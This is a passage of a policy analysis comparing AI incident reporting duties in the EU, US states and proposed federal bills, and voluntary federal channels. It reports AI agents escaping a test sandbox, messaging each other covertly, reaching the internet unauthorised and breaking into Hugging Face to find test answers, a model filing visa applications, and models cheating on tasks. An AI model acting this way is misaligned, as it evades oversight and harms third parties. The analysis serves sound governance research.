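DLA Piper points out that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and that companies have criticized it for this. For example, it is unclear how bad harm to property must be to count as "serious", or how remote a cause a model can be and still have "indirectly" led to a death. The Commission's draft guidance mainly concerns high-risk systems in use, so it may not help much with an agent that escapes from a test. For now, each company makes the first decision about what counts.

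In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv suggested that the company may be reading its duty to report narrowly. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that account is right, there may have been nothing to report, but a regulator would want to check it, and the AI Office was already in contact with the company by then. Guidance with examples from testing would help more than a longer definition, because the next incident will probably differ from the last one.

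The lack of independent investigation is harder to defend. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), Zaheed Kara notes that EU rules do not require an outside investigation of any incident, however serious. The company analyzes the root cause of its own failure. The AI Office's power to evaluate the model is a real check, but testing a model in November may not reveal what a group of agents did in July, particularly if the company has since changed the model or its safeguards. Investigators need the original logs to establish that. The Code requires companies to keep the information they gather about an incident but does not list the raw data they must preserve, and Kara recommends that regulators specify it.

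He also objects that developers do not have to share the lessons of an incident routinely with the rest of the industry. Some confidentiality is useful, because a detailed account of how someone got past a model's CBRN safeguards could help the next person do it. Under the Code, however, signatories must take into account relevant information that the AI Office has sent them or published when they identify a model's risks. The office could therefore remove the sensitive details from a report, send the lesson to every signatory and expect their next risk assessments to reflect it. Nothing obliges the office to do this, and companies that have not signed the Code have not committed to taking such information into account.

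*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. That is far more than New York's new office has, but the unit has to cover every frontier developer that operates in the EU. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the results of companies' own evaluations.

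## Reporting near misses, capabilities and unreleased models: the case for a wider federal duty

Most reporting duties now in force apply only after harm has occurred. California, New York and Illinois make an exception only for a model that dangerously deceives its developer, and the EU's code of practice also covers serious security breaches such as the theft of model weights. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that this is backwards, because officials need incident reports to find out how dangerous an event was. If a company must establish the danger before it owes a report, officials may never get the information they need to assess it.

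The deception category in the state laws sets several conditions, including a materially increased catastrophic risk. Settling any of them could take weeks of work with logs and prompts, and the developer can stop investigating as soon as it decides that one is not met. Arnold and Llerena list what they would ask about the Hugging Face break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures the task put on the agents, how the company noticed and whether it had seen similar behavior before. Even a developer that must file a state report does not have to answer these questions in it.

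Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including surprising events, failures of safety or security measures, and signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking. Companies would still have to report deception or loss of control, but they could also owe a report when neither had occurred. Arnold and Llerena think a duty this wide is reasonable when the reports are short, and they would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. The states have instead combined a narrow definition with a short form.

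Kara's brief for GovAI makes similar recommendations. He wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious near misses would also get an independent investigation. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and someone would check that they did.

Both proposals emphasize unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena expect a growing gap between the models developers use and those they sell, partly because developers are using their own models to speed up AI research. A government that monitors only released products would then fall further behind each year. A near miss inside a laboratory is also an early warning, since the public may be using a similar model a few months later.

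### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the most systematic comparison with other fields. It covers US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim began the work at GovAI, so its agreement with Kara's brief is not entirely independent.

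Wei and Heim distinguish four stages at which someone might report. A hazard is a dangerous condition in a system, such as a model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen. It becomes a situation once the system is exposed to the outside world, for example when the company offers the model to the public. A near miss occurs if a user then extracts the instructions but never uses them. A harm event would be an actual release of the pathogen. The state laws deal almost entirely with harm events.

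In the nine industries, mandatory reporting also generally applies to severe harm. Hospitals must report grave incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. Near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, although Wei and Heim say it could be mandatory. Other industries are therefore a much clearer precedent for reporting near misses than for legally requiring it, and anyone who wants such a duty for AI has to explain why voluntary reporting would not be enough.

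Aviation's voluntary reporting system has collected more than two million reports since 1975, but when the Federal Railroad Administration copied it, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave like airlines, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. There are also so few frontier developers that if one stayed out of a voluntary system, officials could lose sight of a large part of the field.

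Some evidence from hospitals also supports mandatory reporting. *Incident Reporting*, Wald and Shojania's 2001 review for a US health agency, describes a national database of serious hospital events that relied on voluntary reports. It received 1,152 reports in six years, and a comparison with New York's mandatory system suggested that the true number of events was at least twenty times higher. The database's definition of a reportable event included the risk of death or serious injury, yet none of the reports concerned a near miss, so a broad definition is evidently not enough to produce near-miss reports.

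Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes what companies do. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. The requirement may have deterred careless practices. But a data breach is a harm that has already happened, so the result is weak evidence of what reporting near misses would do.

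Wei and Heim also warn that a system rarely serves two purposes well. Learning from incidents requires candid reports, but holding companies accountable requires the power to punish, which makes people less candid. They found a consensus that people should not face penalties for reporting their own near misses. A mandatory system is compatible with this if it penalizes companies that conceal an event and not those that disclose it.

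### How common are near misses?

Supporters of near-miss reporting often argue that near misses are plentiful, while serious accidents are too rare for an agency to learn much from them alone. Wei and Heim give two figures to support this, but both are weaker evidence than they appear.

They attribute the first to a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. The study, *Rates of safety incident reporting in MRI in a large academic medical center* (Mansouri, Aran and colleagues, 2016), analyzed 1,290 incident reports from about 362,000 scans. According to its abstract, however, about 75% of incidents caused no harm, 24% caused temporary or minor harm, and just under 1% caused major harm or death. That is about three harmless incidents for every harmful one. Almost a third of the reports concerned orders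 for diagnostic tests, so many of the harmless incidents were probably never close to a disaster.

The other figure is that near misses may occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Wei and Heim took it from the 2001 review, where Wald and Shojania give a range of 3 to 300 and include errors that reached the patient but happened to do no damage. One of their sources, Barach and Small's *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), gives the same range for near misses and cites earlier work. The upper end resembles Heinrich's much older ratio from industrial safety, which was 300 near misses for every 29 minor injuries and one major injury, but it is unclear whether the range derives from his work. According to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, people often call Heinrich's ratio a law although it was only an estimate.

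The range is too wide for a government to estimate how many reports it would receive. If frontier developers had ten harmful incidents in a year, the range would imply 30 to 3,000 near misses, and nobody has shown that hospital ratios apply to AI.

The better argument for reporting near misses is that they let an agency learn what causes accidents without waiting for one to happen. Barach and Small maintain that the same patterns of failure precede near misses and accidents, and that only the presence or absence of some means of recovery determines which occurs. This seems plausible for AI agents that get out of a test environment, where the same weakness might lead to a harmless web search in one case and a break-in in another. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because most people who ask a model dangerous questions may never have had a realistic chance of building one.

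There is little direct evidence that incident reporting is beneficial. Wald and Shojania found no study showing that it had improved patient outcomes, although they accepted that it had helped in other high-risk industries. Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis for AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an unresolved question.

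### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed the widest duty. His AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the U.S. House in June 2026, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. The Secretary would set thresholds and could base them on capability or other measures instead of computing power. The act could therefore cover a small but dangerous model, or a company that made someone else's model dangerous by fine-tuning it.

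A developer would have seven days to report from the time it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of the following has occurred:

- a model behaves as if it is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain access without authorization
- someone steals model weights or gains unauthorized access to them, or makes an attempt at theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model tries to copy its own weights out
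- a model has capabilities that could seriously help attacks on important software or infrastructure
- a model shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for security or safety
- a model has capabilities that could provide uplift toward CBRN or explosive weapons
- one of these incidents or harms nearly happened
- anything else that the Secretary adds by regulation

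None of these requires an injury. The list omits attacks that a model helped carry out, although such an attack would usually be good evidence of a reportable capability.

The near-miss clause applies only when serious harm was reasonably likely and luck, or something else unrelated to the developer's precautions, prevented it. If a user obtained detailed advice on producing a toxin but gave up because he could not buy the equipment, the developer would probably have to report it. The clause would not apply if the developer's filter had cut him off partway through, because a safeguard would have worked.

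This keeps the number of reports down, since filters presumably stop far more people than luck does, but it discards useful information. Wald and Shojania reserve the term "near miss" for errors caught in time, and Barach and Small value such cases because they show how people recover from a failure. If a company's last line of defense stopped an attack after four others had failed, officials would want to know. Moran's near-miss clause would not require the company to tell them, although it might still have to report the capability that the attack revealed.

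The first category has the opposite problem because it has no threshold of seriousness, and AI agents often do small things that fit it. Arnold and Llerena quote the evaluator METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The bill excludes behavior that appears only because a test was designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do there. Developers would have to judge repeatedly whether this exclusion applies. By contrast, the category for automated research may rarely apply if "unprompted" has its usual meaning, because developers nearly always give their models instructions.

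Moran would require much more detail than the states do. A report would have to include what the developer knows about the cause of the event, any safeguard that failed and the implications for national security. The developer would also have to send supplements as it learned more. The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to inform them of supplements.

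To check compliance, the Secretary could inspect records, issue subpoenas and order a company to produce what it had left out. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation, so a company that reported thirty days late could owe up to $60 million. The bill would also limit how governments and courts could use the reports against the company that filed them.

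### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed an earlier draft called the Great American AI Act, is closer to the state laws. It would keep their four kinds of critical safety incident but remove the requirement of harm from two of them. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, as well as loss of control of a model, even if no harm resulted. The other two kinds, harm from a catastrophic risk and dangerous deception, would stay much the same.

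The table compares what each would require in six hypothetical cases, assuming that Moran's bill covers the model.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| A developer loses control of an agent, which does no harm | No report | Report | Report if the agent tried to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access |
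| A model deceives its developer without materially increasing catastrophic risk | No report | No report | Report, except in some tests |
| A user extracts advice on making a toxin but gives up for lack of equipment | No report | No report | Probably a report |
| Tests show that a new model can give such advice | No report | No report | Report if it could seriously endanger the public |
| A gas attack seriously injures sixty people with a model's expert, non-public help | Report | Report | Probably a report, as evidence of a capability |

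The FRONTIER Act would do a lot to improve security and control but little to reduce CBRN risk. Developers would not have to file incident reports about dangerous capabilities or about users who nearly managed to exploit them. They would, however, have to disclose some of what they know about such capabilities in the reports they publish when they release a model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred, as in Illinois. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The states have the same 24-hour rule, but they apply it to events that will usually have hurt someone already. Under the Act, losing control of a model would itself be an incident. If an agent escaped into a hospital's computers on Tuesday and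 put patients at imminent risk, the developer would have to tell the police by Wednesday, even if no patient had been hurt yet.

Companies of any size would have to report incidents if they had trained a frontier model or begun to. Large developers, which the bill defines as those with revenue of more than $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the previous three years, would have additional duties. They would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a summary, normally every three months, of their assessment of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. California and New York already require something similar. The main change would be that a federal official with access to national security expertise would read the summaries.

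For very large developers, the bill comes close to providing the independent investigations that Kara recommends. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment by a licensed outside organization, which would have access to the company's records, staff and systems. But the Under Secretary would not have to order one, and the assessment would cover the company's handling of risk in general, with no requirement to reconstruct the incident itself.

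A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Smaller frontier developers, which face no penalties under the state laws, would face them too.

### Too many reports

The Frontier Model Forum's warning that a broad mandate would overwhelm officials applies more to Moran's bill than to the FRONTIER Act. Thefts of model weights and losses of control are presumably rare enough for an agency to handle the reports, but attempts by AI agents to get around safeguards may be very common. A company that ran three million agent sessions a day and found one such attempt in every hundred thousand would have thirty reportable events a day, each with its own seven-day deadline.

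A reporting system can in principle handle large numbers of reports. According to Barach and Small, the aviation system received more than 30,000 a year around 2000. But aviation had decades to build up its staff and methods, and its reports came from people describing familiar machines. Wei and Heim accept that a threshold set too low can swamp the system with reports of doubtful value.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine reports and remove identifying details, and using periodic reports for events that do not need a quick response. If an early report would interfere with containing an incident, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later. A workable version might require an individual report within days for a stolen model, an escape or a near miss that only luck prevented from becoming a disaster. Minor attempts to evade controls could go into a quarterly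 table of counts, with a few worked examples. Officials could then see whether such attempts were becoming more common, which might be hard to tell from many separate reports. Moran's bill would require a report on each event, but the Secretary could write guidelines to reduce duplication.

### Vague terms

Neither bill defines loss of control. The vagueness matters less in the state laws, because the event must also have caused a death or an injury. The FRONTIER Act would remove that requirement, so the undefined term alone would determine which events fall in the category. An agent that ignored one instruction to stop and obeyed the next might count, and so might one that nobody could shut down for a week. A company facing penalties of $1 million a day deserves to know which of these it must report.

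The more precise definitions usually proposed can create loopholes. Some state data breach laws used to exempt encrypted data, on the sensible assumption that a thief could not read it. In Kesari's study, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints dropped by roughly another 13% in states that closed the loophole. Vague rules have failed too. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers used unclear federal requirements to deny that their defects were related to safety.

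Barach and Small cite research suggesting that broad, ambiguous definitions of danger help organizations discover risks they had not thought of. Such definitions make sense when reports are not used to punish anyone, because a pilot then loses little by reporting a doubtful case. They are much harder to justify when a wrong guess can lead to a fine.

Arnold and Llerena would have regulators add new kinds of event over time and drop those that have become well understood. Moran's bill would allow the Secretary to add categories but not to remove any. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to require more information in each report but has no provision for adding new kinds of incident. That omission is a serious weakness because the technology changes every few months. Regulations with examples could at least show companies how officials interpret "loss of control".

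### An incentive to test less

The hardest objection to Moran's bill is that it would require developers to report certain dangerous capabilities but not to test for them, so a company could avoid the duty by not testing. The bill excludes behavior that a test elicits, but only in the category of evasion and deception. The exclusion would not cover a discovery by a company's biologists that a new model can assist with a weapon. Companies have other reasons to test, including their own safety policies and the fear of a disaster, but a manager deciding whether to pay for another difficult experiment might well consider what the result would oblige the company to do.

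Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot escape a reporting duty by doing less to assess risk. The FRONTIER Act contains part of this solution. Large developers would have to assess whether each model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, under frameworks that meet federal minimum requirements, and an outside auditor would check every year whether developers had followed those frameworks. But the Act would not require them to report a dangerous capability promptly. The two bills would work better together than either would alone, because the FRONTIER Act would make it harder for companies to remain unaware of what Moran's list would require them to report.

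### Federal and state duties

Moran's bill would leave the state reporting laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting.

The bill does not define "new". The word could mean laws passed after the act, which would leave the existing duties in California, New York and Illinois in place. It could also mean any law that goes beyond federal law, and this reading has some support because the bill bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Companies would probably go to court to settle the question. On either reading, a state could no longer widen its law to include near misses. New York's DIGIT could still recommend doing so in its 2028 report, but the legislature could not act on the advice.

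The first argument for a single rule is that overlapping rules are costly and confusing. Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. This makes it difficult to combine the information and learn from it. AI has not reached that point, since three states use the same definition, but each new state law could bring it closer. Arnold and Llerena add that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with threats to national security. They also find it odd that some state laws restrict sharing companies' disclosures about internal use, since this may be the information federal officials need most.

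The case for treating federal law as a floor rests partly on experience with state laws. Because states had different data breach laws, Kesari could compare what happened when some of them closed a loophole that Congress might have taken years to notice. States also tend to act sooner than Congress, as they have on AI incidents.

A more specific concern about the FRONTIER Act as written is that its ban on state reporting requirements covers more events than its own reporting duty. States could not require developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation" or other events that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, and the act would not require developers to report most of these events to the federal government. Since the Under Secretary could not add them to the list of reportable events, only another act of Congress could make near misses reportable anywhere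 in the country.

Timing could create another gap. The ban has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel. If courts read "new" in the broader sense, developers could go up to six months without having to report to anyone.

Both sides have already made concessions. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports and sue companies that broke the rules, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. California and New York already allow substituted compliance with federal reporting standards at least as strict as their own. The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify in California, because its definition of an incident is broader in most respects than the state's and its deadline is much shorter. Companies could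 then meet both laws with a single report, without preemption.

The US Coast Guard's National Response Center shows how one filing can serve many agencies. It takes reports of incidents such as chemical spills and railroad accidents and passes them to the responsible authorities, which keep their own powers. A similar arrangement for AI would address most of the industry's legitimate complaint about paperwork, but it would not settle who can later require developers to report more. Congress could compromise by preempting state duties only for the events that its own act covers, or by letting the Under Secretary add near misses to the federal duty later.

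Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors may have to reintroduce them. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois take effect two days earlier, on January 1.

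## Reporting through voluntary and national-security channels

Until Congress passes a reporting law, federal officials depend largely on companies to report incidents voluntarily. There is a case for keeping reporting voluntary, with companies using channels they trust and industry practice determining what the reports contain. The Trump administration has mostly taken this approach in 2026, although it has sometimes talked as if reporting were compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum takes a milder position and accepts mandatory reporting of serious, precisely defined incidents.

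### The case for leaving it voluntary

A voluntary system can start almost at once, whereas the duty in Moran's bill would not apply until the Secretary of Commerce had decided which developers it covered. Individual reports can also move faster, because an engineer who finds an agent behaving strangely can call an official she already knows without waiting for lawyers to decide whether the event meets a statutory definition.

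Definitions can also keep up with the technology, because an agency can revise its guidance without waiting for a legislature to amend a law.

Some incident reports are dangerous to circulate. A full account of how a user got a model to explain the production of a nerve agent is close to a set of instructions for getting that explanation again. Intelligence agencies have secure systems for handling such material, and they are more likely than a state office to already know something about the user.

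The most important argument for voluntary reporting is probably that it encourages candor. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those facts help prevent another incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want them. A company with a legal duty to report can have its lawyers write only the few lines that the state laws require. A company that expects no penalty has less reason to hold back and may include information that no legislature thought to ask for.

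### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Companies can also use voluntary channels to warn one another, whereas a report to a regulator does not by itself reach other companies. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including CBRN capabilities.

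Suppose one member finds on a Monday that users are hiding questions about nerve agents in translation requests. It could tell the other five on Tuesday, and they could check their own models and fix any with the same weakness by the end of the week. The state laws would not require a report on any of this.

Close competitors need rules before they will exchange such information. The agreement permits nine uses, all tied to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, detecting threats and designing evaluations. The Forum also made legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

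The government does not take part, although the Forum is exploring ways to share information with it. For now, a company could warn five rivals about a dangerous capability without telling any official. The Forum's issue brief recommends that joining a sharing scheme not trigger a duty to report, because companies would otherwise share less. That is probably true, and telling rivals is better than telling nobody. But without that duty, the agreement cannot replace a reporting system, and the Forum itself describes the two as complementary.

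It is hard to judge how well the agreement works. The Forum says information shared in the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but its brief doesn't describe any of them or give the number of exchanges.

### The June order and the October demand

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, was mainly about cybersecurity and testing. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says it directs federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI and to strengthen the government's own defenses. The defense news site SOFX reports that the order asks leading developers to give the government voluntary access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury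 Department, to confirm software flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. A developer could use the clearinghouse to report a flaw that its model had found in a bank's software, but it is not an obvious place to report that a model had broken into the bank's systems.

Incidents became a White House priority in the fall. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president that committed them to safety controls and audits. The Forum's pilot has a different membership, which includes Amazon and Microsoft but not Nvidia or SpaceX. Trump then named four officials to lead an AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*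 (2026).

On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force told AI companies to disclose such incidents and remedy them, as Axios first reported (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's (2026) summary of the Axios story. Its leaders also warned that delayed notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026).

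The demand appears to have no legal force, so the word "mandate" in the headline was too strong. A presidential task force cannot impose new duties on private companies unless Congress has authorized the executive branch to do so, and the task force has not cited any such authority. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents in which models escape their developers' control.

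Officials may still have practical leverage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before a model's release. A company waiting for that approval has a good reason to answer the task force's questions. But this leverage depends on officials' priorities, which can change from month to month, and it is weaker when a company has no release planned.

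### Ten practices and a wider definition

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. It assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting process. Stan writes that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

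The next day, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the most detailed federal text on AI incidents so far. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices run from preparation and monitoring to shutting down an agent and checking its containment before restarting it. The last three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

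Under the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's policies, controls or security. An incident can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company. As Hoefer explains, the agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. This seems to include an escape that a safeguard stopped at the last moment, which Moran's near-miss clause would leave out. The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyze the root cause, none of which the state laws require in an incident report.

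The voluntary definition is therefore much wider than California's mandatory one, but it excludes anything an adversary directs the model to do. The table applies this definition, the Forum's agreement and the process that Michael is building to four hypothetical events.

| Event | Forum agreement | Control incident under the federal practices | Task force process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Covered, as a threat | No, because a person did it | Covered, as a breach |
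| An agent escapes from a test without instructions and does no harm | Possibly, as a sign of autonomy | Yes | Probably covered |
| A user gets past the safeguards and extracts advice on making a toxin | Covered, as a jailbreak | No, because the user directed the model | Covered, as a jailbreak |
| Tests show that a new model can give such advice | Covered, as a dangerous capability | No | Unclear |

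Only one of these channels clearly covers a CBRN capability that a company finds in its own tests, and that channel does not include the government. CAISI may discover the capability through its own testing, but only if it has the right model and tests for the right things.

### What exists in December

Michael's process was still being developed in mid-November. On November 12, the task force discussed standards for how developers should report safety incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, describes these as possible approaches, with no rule or legal protection adopted. NIST was also at an early stage. Its November 2 bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), listed the sharing of incident information among areas for future work.

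In early December, the task force and the six companies that signed the accord agreed on five deadlines, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. None of the deadlines concerns incident reporting, and the pledges remain voluntary.

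Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027.

### Checking a report that nobody had to file

No one is responsible for checking that a voluntary report is complete. Lying to federal officials in a voluntary report is a crime, but leaving something out is generally lawful if there was no duty to disclose it. A company could accurately describe an AI agent's escape and omit the two earlier escapes that should have warned it.

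An outside auditor with access to a company's logs could compare them with what the company told the government, and the October practices would give the auditor good logs to work from. But the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, and an auditor will check incident reports only if the company hires it to do so. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let companies set up an industry body with its own rules for safety and security. In American finance, such a body can discipline brokerage firms effectively because federal law makes them join. Without a similar law, an AI body could at most expel a member, and expulsion might not deter a company with something to hide.

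A company that says nothing faces no federal penalty, but it may still owe a report in the EU or, after a grave enough event, in California. The usual argument for reporting voluntarily is that a victim or an employee may reveal the incident anyway, and officials will remember who kept quiet. That is reasonable for break-ins, which leave traces on other people's computers, but much weaker for CBRN risk, where there may be no victim to complain and perhaps only three people at the company know. The Pentagon could bind at least its own suppliers without a new law by making reporting a condition of its contracts with developers.

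Voluntary reports can also be slow. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and that it later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A deadline would have limited how long the company could investigate before telling anyone, though it would not have helped the company detect the breach.

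### Candor without protection

The best argument for the task force's voluntary approach is that companies will report freely if reporting carries no penalty. Its leaders weakened that argument in October when they threatened unspecified consequences for late reports and offered no protection in return. A company that discovers a two-month-old incident now has some reason to question whether to report it.

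At the November meeting, officials discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on the software company Emergent's news page, also describes a recommendation that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report. The Reuters account that EconoTimes relays is safer to rely on, and it mentions no new protection. Even if Emergent is right, advice to federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing.

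The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability for sharing certain information about cyber threats, but it expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. It covers threat indicators and defensive measures, so it might protect a developer that shares details of an attack on its servers. It would less clearly cover a candid account of why the developer's own agent attacked someone else.

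### Congress, the states and the public

No statute governs the federal channel, so none requires officials to publish totals or tell Congress what they receive. The state laws do require anonymized annual reports, and Moran's bill would require officials to tell congressional leaders about the most urgent cases. A journalist who requested the voluntary reports under federal records law would probably get little, since agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information.

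Supporters would say that confidentiality is partly intended, because a company will not describe a gap in its CBRN safeguards if the description may become public. Congressional committees can also use closed briefings and subpoenas to get information without making dangerous details public, but they have to know that something happened before they can ask about it. The task force could keep those details secret and still publish how many reports it received, from how many companies and of what general kind, without helping anyone misuse a model.

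The supporters' most practical reply is that no federal duty exists yet. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI in early December, including a revised FRONTIER Act that would no longer override stronger state laws. Under the strictest, the draft SAFE AI Act, most measures would take effect only after 18 months. The government needs to learn about incidents in the meantime, and the October practices are a sensible start. This supports building the voluntary channel now, but it gives Congress no reason to leave reporting voluntary afterwards.

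## Do reporting duties bring incidents to light? The evidence of 2026

Mandatory reports played little visible part in revealing the AI incidents of 2026. According to GovAI, the public learned of them from independent researchers, the developers themselves, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. The reporting laws may cover the wrong events, but they are also new, and officials may be receiving reports privately. The breach of Hugging Face in July is the best-documented case, so it is a good test of what each law would require.

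### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to May 12, two months before the breach. That day, agents that should have been working separately began leaving one another messages on an internal service. On May 26 an agent reached the internet without OpenAI's permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the same service in early July did not understand what the messages meant. Staff rebuilt the service, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by July 11 the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

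Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and informed Hugging Face and the public on July 21. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

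The disclosure came quickly, two days after the alert, but that was eight weeks after the agents first reached the internet and five days after the victim went public.

The company's first account was incomplete. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents had been looking for the answers to a test. A week later it added that they had also used accounts on four other online services. OpenAI staff gave more detail at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. According to Küsters's description of the talk in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the agents' messages had come to light only because of the outage. The written account of August 26 disclosed that an internal team had seen some of these messages in late May. A single report filed within California's 15-day deadline could easily have left out this missed warning, which is probably the most important fact for anyone trying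 to prevent a repeat.

### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organization, to investigate the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

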